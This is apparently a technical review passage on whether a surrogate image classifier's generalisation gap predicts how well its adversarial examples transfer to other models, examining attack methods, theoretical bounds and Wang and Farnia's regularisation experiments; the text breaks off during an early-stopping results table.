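# Does a model's generalisation gap predict how well its adversarial examples transfer to other models?

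## What the generalisation gap and the transfer rate measure

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The alteration can be too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed GoogLeNet's classification of an image by altering each pixel value by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image. Many adversarial examples also fool models that the attacker did not use to make them, which is called transfer. Transfer lets an attacker target a system whose inner workings are secret. The attacker builds or downloads a model for the same task, called the surrogate, makes adversarial examples on it, and submits them to the real system, called the target. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) describes a version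 of this threat in which the attacker knows everything about the surrogate and sends the target no queries while making the examples.

The transfer rate depends heavily on which surrogate the attacker picks. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, compared 48 image classifiers. Against one of them, a randomly chosen surrogate had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than an attack that uses no surrogate and queries the target a couple of thousand times. Defenders, in turn, don't know which surrogate an attacker will pick. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, attacked 60 detectors of faked faces. Averaged over surrogates, their two attacks succeeded 7.21% and 19.52% of the time. When they took the best surrogate and attack for each image, success rose to 64.48%,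 even though they had excluded surrogates that shared the target's exact architecture or its full set of fake training images.

It would be convenient to judge a surrogate from its own accuracy figures, with no access to the target. Wang and Farnia (2023), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, proposed using the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a surrogate's training and test accuracy. The smaller the gap, the better the surrogate's adversarial examples should transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) takes up the same question and explains the idea's appeal. Generalisation concerns a model's performance on unseen data, and transfer concerns an adversarial example's performance on unseen models. But this resemblance between the definitions doesn't show that the two quantities are correlated.

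### How an attacker makes an adversarial example

Write f for the model, x for the input, y for its correct label and ℓ for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The attacker leaves the model's weights alone and changes the input so as to increase the loss:

max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make, measured in a stated norm. An L∞ budget caps the change to each colour value separately, while an L2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attack change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 colour values, such a perturbation can have an L2 length of up to 1.74.

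Finding δ takes the least computation when the attack uses a single step along the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ). The L2 form of the fast gradient method (FGM) scales the gradient to length ε without changing its direction: δ = ε · ∇ₓℓ / ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this form as "Fast Gradient L2".

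A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the products, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive. One picture scores +1.5. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lowers each value that has a positive weight by that amount and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0006, but together they lower it by 1.93, to −0.43. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

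A second classifier, with weights of the same size, also scored the original picture at +1.5. If its weights agree in sign with the first classifier's in 90% of places, the same alteration lowers its score by 1.54, just enough for the attack to transfer. At 80% agreement, the score falls by 1.16 and the answer stays "cat". The outcome depends on gradient similarity, the cosine between the two models' loss gradients (0.8 in the first case, 0.6 in the second). The calculation does not use either classifier's training or test accuracy.

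Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step many times with a smaller step size α, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the result back inside the budget whenever it strays out:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(f(xₜ), y)))

where Π is the pulling back. This solves the maximisation much better on the surrogate. It need not help on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran FGSM and a ten-step version of it on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Going from one step to ten raised the error of ResNet-50 itself from 49.2% to 99.6%. On VGG-16, another convolutional network, the same change lowered the error from 54.6% to 36.5%, and on a vision transformer from 11.9% to 7.5%. Convolutional networks and vision transformers are two model families, groups of models with the same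 basic architecture, and the much lower figures for the transformer are one reason to keep track of family when comparing surrogates.

### The generalisation gap

A model's generalisation gap is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. It's easy to confuse with test error, the share of test inputs the model gets wrong. Four hypothetical ten-class classifiers show the difference.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test error | Generalisation gap |
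|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 10% | 10 points |
| B | 65% | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| C | 92% | 90% | 10% | 2 points |
| D (untrained, guessing) | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0 points |

Models A and B have the same gap, although B is wrong nearly half the time. Models A and C are equally accurate on test data, but A's gap is five times as large. Model D has a gap of zero but has learned nothing, so the hypothesis only makes sense among models that have learned the task reasonably well.

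Test error equals training error plus the gap. When a network fits its training set perfectly, as A does, the gap equals the test error, so experiments on such networks cannot show which of the two correlates with transfer. The two differ only when training accuracy is below 100%.

Early stopping, for example, does this. The trainer checks performance on held-out validation data and ends training when it is best, before the model overfits. Adversarial training can do it too. The trainer repeatedly perturbs each training input with an attack such as PGD and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input, so that the finished model resists attacks of that kind.

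Adversarial training also has a robust generalisation gap, which is the same subtraction carried out on adversarially perturbed training and test inputs. It can behave quite differently from the ordinary gap. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Error on perturbed test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. In ordinary training, test performance usually keeps improving. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) cites an earlier finding that the gap in robust accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

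How to read Wang and Farnia's hypothesis depends on whether they measured the gap on clean or perturbed inputs. They trained their surrogates adversarially, but their main text defines the gap only as the accuracy gap "between the training and test sets". Their largest CIFAR-10 gap is 0.579, so test accuracy in that case was at most about 42%, which would be poor for clean images but fairly ordinary for perturbed ones. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that they measured the robust gap.

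### Counting transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. Wang, Ge and colleagues count all the examples. Wang and Farnia count only examples whose original inputs the target classified correctly, and so do Mamede and colleagues, who want to separate failures caused by the attack from mistakes the target already made.

A stricter approach also requires the example to fool the surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a fooling rate Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) likewise counts a transfer only when both models change their answers.

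Take ten inputs, all of which the surrogate classifies correctly before the attack.

| Input | Target before attack | Attack fools surrogate? | Target after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | yes | wrong |
| 2 | right | yes | wrong |
| 3 | right | yes | wrong |
| 4 | right | yes | right |
| 5 | right | no | wrong |
| 6 | right | no | right |
| 7 | right | no | right |
| 8 | right | no | right |
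| 9 | wrong | no | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | no | wrong |

The target is wrong on six of the ten examples, a rate of 60%. It was already wrong on inputs 9 and 10 before the attack, and excluding them leaves four successes among eight inputs, or 50%. Requiring the attack to fool the surrogate as well removes input 5, which leaves three successes. That is 37.5% of the eight inputs that the target first got right, or 75% of the four examples that fooled the surrogate, as in Q/P. The stricter condition can therefore lower or raise the rate, depending on the denominator.

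Other studies report accuracy instead. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) uses the drop in the target's accuracy, which here is 40 points, from 80% to 40%. Awad and colleagues report the target's accuracy on the adversarial examples, which here is 40%. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

Cases like input 5 do occur. In the FGSM experiment, the examples misled the surrogate, ResNet-50, 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6% of the time, so at least 5.4% of them misled VGG-16 while ResNet-50 still answered correctly. Such cases hardly matter when an attack fools the surrogate on nearly every input, as the ten-step attack did. They matter much more for adversarially trained surrogates, which resist a large share of attacks (about half, in the experiments of Rice and colleagues). Wang and Farnia used surrogates of this kind and did not require the surrogate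 to be fooled, so a change in training that made the surrogate easier to attack could raise their transfer rate even if the examples that fooled the surrogate were no more likely than before to fool the target.

Maho and colleagues object to all these counts because they ignore distortion. Fooling a robust surrogate takes a large perturbation, and a large perturbation in any direction will fool most weaker targets. They instead measure how far the attacker must move in the direction given by the surrogate before the target errs. Their objection is serious when surrogates produce perturbations of different sizes, but less so when every surrogate has the same fixed budget, since FGM and FGSM normally use all of it.

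### What "predict" could mean

The weakest claim is that when a given surrogate's generalisation gap shrinks, its transfer rate rises. Even if this always holds, the smaller gap may not be the cause, because whatever reduced it may also have changed something else, such as input smoothness (how slowly the loss gradient changes as the input changes).

An attacker choosing among twenty models needs the gap to rank them correctly, which is a stronger requirement than predicting whether a change to one model will raise or lower its transfer rate. Suppose training changes shrink surrogate A's gap from 50 points to 30 and raise its transfer rate from 10% to 15%, and shrink surrogate B's gap from 30 points to 10 and raise its rate from 5% to 9%. Each model transfers better as its gap shrinks, but A is the better surrogate both before and after the changes, despite its larger gap.

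Ranking surrogates by their gap is also difficult because a surrogate's gap on a given dataset is the same for every target, while the best surrogate can change with the target. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that surrogates without robust training did better than robust ones by 35.19 percentage points on average against an ordinary ResNet-50, but robust surrogates did better by 6.42 points against robust targets. Awad and colleagues also found robust surrogates stronger against robust targets, but with a different attack they found them stronger against ordinary targets too. Average target accuracy was 26.58% under attacks from robust surrogates and 32.88% under attacks from ordinary ones. The order may therefore depend on the attack as well. Robustness can also be measured on the surrogate alone, but *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025)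 concluded that it was not a significant factor in how well attacks transferred from ten defended CIFAR-10 models, one from each tenth of a robustness ranking.

In its most demanding sense, "predict" means giving an accurate transfer rate for a new surrogate and a new target, say 30% give or take five percentage points, as a risk assessment requires. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose to estimate risk by regression, using surrogates chosen for high and low similarity to the target. Their similarity measure compares the two models' internal activations, so a company can use it to test its own system, but an outsider who has only the surrogate cannot use it.

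All three senses concern rates over many inputs, not whether a particular example will transfer. Katzir and Elovici argue that an attacker without inside knowledge of the target practically cannot predict the latter. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST images and tried them on 100 targets that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. The share of targets an example fooled had a standard deviation of 0.02 among examples made from the same image and 0.18 across all the examples. Much of the variation therefore came from the choice of image, which the surrogate's generalisation gap cannot explain because it is the same for every image.

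## What theory says about generalisation and transfer

Wang and Farnia hypothesise that surrogates with smaller accuracy gaps produce adversarial examples that fool more models, and they support this with a theorem and experiments. However, the theorem compares an attack's strength on training images with its strength on new images. Deriving the hypothesis from it requires extra assumptions, which fail in some very simple cases.

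### The adversarial example game

The argument starts from a game that Bose and colleagues proposed in 2020. The attacker moves first and chooses an attack scheme δ, a rule that assigns a perturbation to every image x with label y. The defender then picks, from a given class of networks, the one with the lowest loss on the perturbed images. The attacker wants even that lowest loss to be high:

max over δ of min over v of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_v(xᵢ + δ(xᵢ, yᵢ)), yᵢ)

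Here n is the number of training images and f_v is the network with weights v. Adversarial training reverses the order, so the trainer sets the weights first and the attacker responds to them. The two problems can have different solutions. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2021 that the game doesn't always have a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed choices that neither player would want to change.

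The inner minimum is the attack's transfer score, which has two versions:

L̂(δ) = min over v of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_v(xᵢ + δ(xᵢ, yᵢ)), yᵢ)

L(δ) = min over v of E[ℓ(f_v(X + δ(X, Y)), Y)]

The empirical score L̂ uses the n training images, while the population score L uses the expected loss over the distribution those images come from. If L is high, every network in the class does badly on the perturbed images, even one trained on those very perturbations. The target networks in Wang and Farnia's experiments were easier to fool because they were trained without adversarial examples.

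The attack generalisation error, ε_gen(δ) = L̂(δ) − L(δ), is the attack's score on the training images minus its score on new ones. It is positive when the attack is stronger on the training images.

### How a surrogate determines an attack

The game on its own has no surrogate in it, so Wang and Farnia need a rule that turns a surrogate into an attack. A fixed perturbation budget won't do, because a neural network can have several equally damaging perturbations within the same budget. They charge the attacker for the size of the perturbation instead. The λ-optimal attack on a surrogate h_w, where w stands for its weights, maximises

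E[ℓ(h_w(X + δ(X, Y)), Y)] − (λ/2)·E[‖δ(X, Y)‖²]

A larger λ makes perturbations more expensive and therefore smaller.

Their Proposition 1 concerns surrogates whose loss gradient changes by at most λ for each unit of change in the input. Such a surrogate has exactly one λ-optimal attack. In the proof, Wang and Farnia first note that the attacker can solve the problem for each image separately. The penalty then curves the objective downwards at least as strongly as the loss can curve it upwards, which leaves a single peak. At the peak the slope is zero, so

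δ* = (1/λ)·∇ₓℓ(h_w(x + δ*), y)

In other words, the perturbation is the surrogate's loss gradient at the perturbed image, divided by λ.

Wang and Farnia describe a one-to-one match between smooth classifiers and attacks. Each classifier determines a single attack, but two classifiers share an attack if their losses differ by a constant, because their gradients are the same.

### Theorem 1

The theorem gives an upper limit on the attack generalisation error of the λ-optimal attack. With probability at least 1 − ω, for every surrogate in the class,

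ε_gen(δ*) ≤ O( c·√(log(1/ω)/n) + (B + L_w/λ)·(R_V + L_w·R_w/τ²)·log(n)·log(D)/n )

The O means "up to a constant factor", so nobody can read an actual number off the formula.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of training images |
| ω | the chance that the limit fails |
| c | largest possible value of the loss |
| B | upper limit on the norm of the matrix that holds all the training images |
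| D | largest dimension of any weight matrix |
| L_w | Lipschitz term: an upper limit on how much the surrogate's output changes per unit of change in its input |
| R_w | capacity term of the surrogate |
| R_V | largest capacity of any target in the class |
| τ | safety margin, between 0 and 1, by which λ must exceed the limit on the surrogate's curvature |

The two surrogate terms depend only on the weights and the activation functions:

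L_w = ∏ᵢ γᵢ‖Wᵢ‖₂

R_w = (Σᵢ ∏_{j≤i} γⱼ‖Wⱼ‖₂) · (Σᵢ (‖Wᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The norm ‖Wᵢ‖₂ is the largest singular value of layer i's weight matrix, the most the matrix can stretch any input. The constant γᵢ bounds the slope and curvature of that layer's activation function. The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ adds up the lengths of a matrix's rows, so the second factor of R_w is large when a matrix acts strongly in many directions.

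Suppose a network has three weight matrices, each with a largest singular value of 2, and every γᵢ is 1. Then L_w is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the first factor of R_w is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. Spectral normalisation with β = 1 scales each matrix so that its largest singular value is 1. This reduces L_w to 1 and the first factor of R_w to 3. The second factor stays the same because scaling a matrix doesn't affect it, so the product L_w·R_w falls to 3/112 of its former value. This is why Wang and Farnia chose spectral normalisation for their experiments, where it came with both a smaller generalisation gap and adversarial examples that transferred better.

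The theorem's assumptions are quite far from the conditions in those experiments. The surrogate's activation functions must have a bounded second derivative, which rules out the ReLU because it has a kink. AlexNet, one of the surrogates in the experiments, normally uses ReLUs. The theorem also covers only small perturbations, of length at most L_w/λ. Since λ must be larger than the product of L_w and the first factor of R_w, which is 112 in the example, the perturbation must be shorter than 8/112, or about 0.07. For a network with eight such layers, the limit is about 0.002. By comparison, an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR image allows a length of up to 1.74.

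Wang and Farnia also acknowledge that their proof cannot directly capture how generalisation and optimisation interact. It uses uniform convergence, which bounds the difference between training and population loss for all the networks in the class at once, regardless of which network training finds. They suggest extending the analysis to benign overfitting, where a network fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data.

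### From the theorem to the hypothesis

An attacker cares about the population score, L = L̂ − ε_gen, where L̂ is the empirical score and ε_gen is the attack generalisation error. Theorem 1 bounds only ε_gen. For example, an attack with an empirical score of 2.0 and an attack generalisation error of 0.5 has a population score of 1.5. If regularising the surrogate cuts the error to 0.1 but also cuts the empirical score to 1.2, the population score falls to 1.1, so the attack transfers worse even though it generalises better.

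Wang and Farnia think that stronger regularisation lowers the score on training data. They see this as support for their argument, because if transfer on test images rises while the training score falls, the attack generalisation error must have shrunk. That reasoning is valid, but their tables contain no transfer scores on training images, so the fall in the training score is an assumption.

The empirical score is also a problem when the class of targets is large, because the defender only has to find one network that classifies the perturbed training images correctly, and big networks are good at memorising. One of Wang and Farnia's adversarially trained AlexNets classified 100% of its FGM-perturbed CIFAR-10 training images correctly. If the target class contains a network that can do the same, L̂ is close to zero for any attack. The attack generalisation error is then about zero or negative,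 so an upper limit on it is no use to the attacker.

Theorem 1 doesn't include the surrogate's accuracy gap. The supplement describes the accuracies in its tables as those on adversarially perturbed training and test images, so the measured gap is the robust generalisation gap. The theorem is indirectly connected to the accuracy gap because it extends bounds on ordinary generalisation that Bartlett and colleagues published in 2017. Both sets of bounds grow with the singular values of the weight matrices. Shrinking the weights therefore lowers the upper bounds on both the accuracy gap and the attack generalisation error, but the two quantities themselves don't have to fall together.

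A constant classifier, such as a network that answers "cat" for every image, shows how much Theorem 1 and the hypothesis can differ. Like an untrained model, it has a gap of zero. Its loss never changes with the input, so every gradient is zero and the λ-optimal attack leaves every image unchanged. Yet the upper limit in Theorem 1 is lowest here, because L_w and L_w·R_w both go to zero as the weights do. The hypothesis only makes sense for networks that have learned the task, so this example doesn't refute it, but Theorem 1 has no such condition.

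The size of the perturbation is a problem even with a surrogate that works. The two linear "cat" classifiers from the earlier example have weights of ±0.02 that agree in sign in 90% of places. If the surrogate's loss for a cat picture is minus its score, the gradient is 0.02 in size at every pixel value, so with λ = 2 the attack changes each value by 0.01. This lowers the target's score by 0.49, enough to change its answer on a picture that scored +0.4.

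Halving all the surrogate's weights halves its scores but changes none of their signs, so its answers, training and test accuracy, and gap stay the same. The attack now changes each pixel value by only 0.005. This lowers the target's score by 0.25, and the target still classifies the picture as a cat. L_w has halved and the upper limit in Theorem 1 has fallen, but the attack no longer transfers.

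An attacker could compensate by choosing a smaller λ. Wang and Farnia's experiments also avoid the problem, because they fix the budget and FGM always uses all of it. But this means the experiments don't use the attack that the theorem describes.

### Input smoothness and gradient similarity

Other theoretical work aims to limit transfer itself. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training ensembles whose members aren't fooled by the same adversarial examples, uses two properties of the models.

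One is input smoothness. A model is κ-smooth if, for every label y and every pair of inputs,

‖∇ₓℓ(x₁, y) − ∇ₓℓ(x₂, y)‖₂ ≤ κ·‖x₁ − x₂‖₂

A smaller κ means a smoother model, and at κ = 0 the loss is linear in the input. The other property is gradient similarity, which appears in the paper's lower bound as S, the smallest cosine between the surrogate's and the target's loss gradients over all inputs and labels.

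The bound is for targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong label. It counts a transfer only if both models classify the original correctly and both give the attacker's label afterwards. Write F for the surrogate, G for the target, η_F and η_G for their test errors, ε for the L2 budget, and p for the probability that the attack works on the surrogate. Then

Pr(transfer) ≥ p − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(2 − p) + c_F·p]/(c_G + ε) − [ε·p/(c_G + ε)]·√(2 − 2S)

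The proof treats each model's loss as linear along the perturbation, which introduces an error of at most κε²/2 from curvature. The quantities c_F and c_G compare the change in loss that the attack needs, corrected for this error, with the size of each model's gradient. If the perturbation lowers the surrogate's loss for the attacker's label, and the target's gradient points in a similar direction, it also lowers the target's loss for that label. The factor √(2 − 2S) is the distance between two unit vectors with cosine similarity S. It is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.63 when their cosine similarity is 0.8, and 1.41 when they are at right angles.

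The bound depends on the surrogate's test error, η_F, and not directly on its generalisation gap. For a surrogate that fits its training set perfectly, closing the gap lowers test error and so raises the bound. If the gap closes because training accuracy falls while test accuracy stays the same, η_F doesn't change, and the bound changes only if the training method also altered something else, such as smoothness or gradient similarity.

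The bound gives only a weak guarantee. If the surrogate and the target are the same model, with no test errors and an attack that always works, transfer is certain, but the right-hand side reduces to (c_G − c_F)/(c_G + ε). c_F is defined as the largest value over all inputs plus the curvature correction, and c_G as the smallest value minus that correction, so c_G can't exceed c_F for a single model. The guaranteed transfer rate is therefore zero or less, as long as c_G + ε is positive, which the paper's interpretation of the formula requires. The formula is more useful for seeing whether each factor raises or lowers transfer than for calculating a transfer rate.

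*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* restates the bound for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. It also replaces κ, a worst case over all pairs of inputs, with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This measure is local, and a researcher can average it over a sample of images. Its authors conjecture that, among accurate surrogates under a strong attack, the balance between smoothness and gradient similarity correlates strongly with transfer. They list Wang and Farnia's hypothesis among the claims their experiments contradict.

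The two papers seem to give opposite advice about smoothness. *TRS* makes models smoother to reduce transfer, and *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* makes surrogates smoother to increase it. The difference lies in what happens to the gradients. *TRS* also has an upper bound:

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εM(1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − κε²)

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean data, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's label on a clean input, M is the largest gradient length, and S̄ is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive. Lowering κ lowers the upper bound and raises the lower bound, so transfer depends more closely on gradient similarity. The ensemble's designers want smooth models with gradients at right angles, because such models share few adversarial examples. An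 attacker wants a smooth surrogate whose gradients align with the target's.

This gives another possible explanation for Wang and Farnia's results, and a lemma in their proof supports it. The lemma, which comes from earlier work by Farnia and colleagues, shows that the surrogate's loss is κ-smooth, with κ equal to L_w times the first factor of R_w. In the three-layer example, spectral normalisation reduces that limit from 112 to 3. Capping the weights therefore restricts the network's capacity and also makes its loss smoother. If transfer then increases, the reason could be the smaller generalisation gap or the smoother loss, and Theorem 1 can't be used to determine which.

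The rival account, based on smoothness and gradient similarity, doesn't let an attacker predict transfer either. The attacker can measure the surrogate's smoothness, but measuring gradient similarity requires the target's gradients, which the attacker doesn't have.

### New images and new models

Researchers often explain transfer by analogy with generalisation, saying that an adversarial example can overfit the surrogate just as a model can overfit its training data. The surrogate's accuracy gap does not measure this kind of overfitting. When Wang, Ge and colleagues increased the number of attack steps from one to ten, transfer to VGG-16 fell, even though the surrogate, and therefore its accuracy gap, stayed the same.

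Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into mathematics for attacks that use several surrogates at once. They treat models as random draws from a distribution. Let L_P(z) be the expected loss that an adversarial example z causes over that distribution, and let z* be the example within the budget ε that causes the most. The transferability error is the shortfall:

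TE(z, ε) = L_P(z*) − L_P(z)

This puts models where learning theory normally has data. The differences between the three kinds of error are easiest to see side by side.

| Quantity | What someone fits | Fitted to | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | the surrogate's weights | training images | new images |
| Attack generalisation error | an attack scheme, by way of the surrogate | training images | new images |
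| Transferability error | a single adversarial example | one or more surrogates | new models |

For squared loss, Yao and colleagues split the transferability error into parts:

TE = L_P(z*) − (f̃(x) − y)² − Var(f(x))

Vulnerability is the squared difference between the correct label and f̃(x), the average prediction over all models. Diversity is the variance of the models' predictions. The transferability error is small when both are large. Suppose the correct label is +1 and two models output −1 and 0 on an adversarial example. Their average output is −0.5, so vulnerability is 2.25 and diversity is 0.25. These add up to 2.5, which is the average of the two models' losses, 4 and 1.

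A high average loss doesn't always mean a high transfer rate, though. If the two models output −3 and +1, the average loss is 8 but only one model is wrong, whereas if both output −0.5, the average loss is 2.25 and both are wrong. In practice, diversity made little difference to the loss. Yao and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with examples made on small networks and found that the variance was about ten times smaller than the loss as the attack progressed.

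They also prove an upper bound on the transferability error. The bound has two terms, which both shrink as the number of surrogates increases, and one of them grows with the size of the surrogates' weights. They therefore recommend using more surrogates, more diverse ones, and simpler ones where overfitting is a problem. The last recommendation is the closest this theory comes to Wang and Farnia's hypothesis, but it relies on weight norms rather than an accuracy gap.

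The limit is also far too loose for the paper's attacks, which used ensembles of at most 18 models. At 95% confidence, the term that doesn't involve the weights is at least 9.6/√N times the largest possible loss, even if the N surrogates are completely independent, so it exceeds the largest possible transferability error unless N is at least 92.

Yao and colleagues say, fairly, that the similar form of the two kinds of limit "suggests the possible validity" of the analogy. Ordinary learning theory assumes that each training image is an independent draw, but surrogates are usually trained on similar data, so they are not independent, and the proof needs an extra term for how strongly they depend on one another. The main theorem also assumes that surrogates and targets come from the same distribution, which an attacker facing an unknown system can't count on. Under that assumption, the constant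 classifier is harmless, because if every surrogate were constant, every target would be too, and no perturbation would be better than any other.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, allow the surrogates and the targets to come from different distributions. A ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer target may share a training set, but they differ in architecture and training method, so the target isn't just another draw of the same kind. For an adversarial example x̂, they define risk as the attack's expected failure and write

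R_T(x̂) = R_S(x̂) + [R_T(x̂) − R_S(x̂)]

where R_T is the risk over targets and R_S the risk over surrogates. The bracket is what they call the transferability gap. Their upper limit on R_T adds up the failure measured on the surrogates at hand, a sharpness term, a measure of the discrepancy between surrogates and targets, and allowances for the choice of constants and the finite number of surrogates. Sharpness here means how much the attack weakens when someone moves the adversarial example slightly, with the models' weights left alone.

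The limit depends heavily on the discrepancy term, which in its simplest version is the largest difference between average target loss and average surrogate loss over all the examples that succeed against the surrogates. The transferability gap of any such example can't exceed this maximum, so this part of the limit is true almost by definition. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can't calculate the term without the targets, and they use it as a guide for choosing varied surrogates.

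Their limit does not include the surrogate's training accuracy or test accuracy. It also does not cover an attacker with a single surrogate, the case that Wang and Farnia tested. The allowance for K surrogates has K − 1 in its denominator, so there is no finite limit when K = 1.

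## Experiments that shrink the gap by regularising the surrogate

Theorem 1 gives a reason to keep a surrogate's weight matrices small, but it doesn't connect the surrogate's accuracy gap with transfer, so the case for the hypothesis rests on experiments. Wang and Farnia trained surrogates with and without regularisation (changes to training that discourage overfitting) and compared their transfer rates. They tested spectral normalisation and early stopping. In all 72 comparisons in their two main tables, the regularised surrogate had the smaller gap and the higher transfer rate. In some cases in their supplement, however, regularisation raised transfer while the gap stayed the same or grew.

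### How they set up the comparison

AlexNet and Inception served as surrogates, and VGG-16 and ResNet-18 as targets. All four are convolutional networks, so the experiments don't cover transfer between model families. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house-number digits photographed from the street).

Wang and Farnia split each training set in half, with one half for the surrogate and the other for the target, to separate the effects of the two networks' generalisation. For the CIFAR sets this left 25,000 images per network, which probably made the gaps larger than usual. They trained every network for 100 epochs, or passes through its data, using adversarial training with PGD for the surrogates and ordinary training for the targets.

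The attacks were FGM, iterative FGM, and PGD with 15 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. The budget was 5% of the images' average L2 norm for L2 attacks and 8/255 for L∞ attacks. The transfer rate counted only test images that the target had classified correctly before the attack.

### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation replaces each weight matrix W in the surrogate with

W̃ = W / max{1, ‖W‖₂/β}

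where ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value and β is the cap. Take a matrix with rows (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 2), which is twice as long, and the input (1, −1) into (0.4, −0.4), which is less than half as long. No input grows by more than a factor of two, so ‖W‖₂ = 2. With β = 1, the formula divides the matrix by 2, which gives rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) and a largest singular value of 1. With β = 1.3, it divides by about 1.54. With β = 3, the matrix is already under the cap and stays as it is.

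The caps multiply across layers, so eight matrices at β = 3 can together stretch an input by a factor of up to 6,561. The limit is about 8 at β = 1.3 and 1 at β = 1.

A convolutional layer also multiplies its input by a matrix, but a very large one. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, developed an efficient way to cap the spectral norm of such layers, aiming to make adversarial training generalise better. On CIFAR-10, the cap improved an AlexNet's accuracy on perturbed test images by 9 percentage points with FGM training and by 11 with PGD training.

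Wang and Farnia tried caps of 1, 1.3, 1.6, 2 and 3 and reported results for the one that did best on validation images, which was nearly always 1. The results below are for PGD with the L2 budget.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Gap (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 | Transfer to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 54.5 → 34.2 | 10.5% → 16.2% | 8.7% → 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception | 50.8 → 25.8 | 10.4% → 15.0% | 8.4% → 13.4% |
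| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 78.9 → 60.1 | 22.9% → 32.3% | 26.0% → 35.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Inception | 60.2 → 49.4 | 30.3% → 33.0% | 27.0% → 30.1% |
| SVHN | AlexNet | 29.8 → 19.9 | 21.1% → 27.6% | 22.5% → 29.2% |
| SVHN | Inception | 34.2 → 11.5 | 19.3% → 33.9% | 17.7% → 31.3% |

The improvement for Inception is large on SVHN and small on CIFAR-100, where transfer to VGG-16 rose by 2.7 points. Wang and Farnia give a range of ±1.7 points for the transfer rates both before and after regularisation, so the ranges overlap. On CIFAR-10, about 85% of the examples still failed against the target after regularisation. Transfer was much higher with PGD and the L∞ budget, where normalising the Inception surrogate on CIFAR-10 narrowed its gap from 18.4 to 8.2 points and raised transfer to VGG-16 from 41.9% to 49.7%.

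### Early stopping

For early stopping, Wang and Farnia used 30% of the test images as validation data and measured test accuracy on the other 70%. In the PGD results, again with the L2 budget, the gap shrank far more than it had under spectral normalisation.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 100% → 54.8% | 42.1% → 48.7% | 57.9 → 6.1 | 9.8% → 15.4% |
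| CIFAR-10 | Inception | 97.0% → 59.1% | 45.3% → 51.8% | 51.7 → 7.3 | 12.7% → 19.8% |
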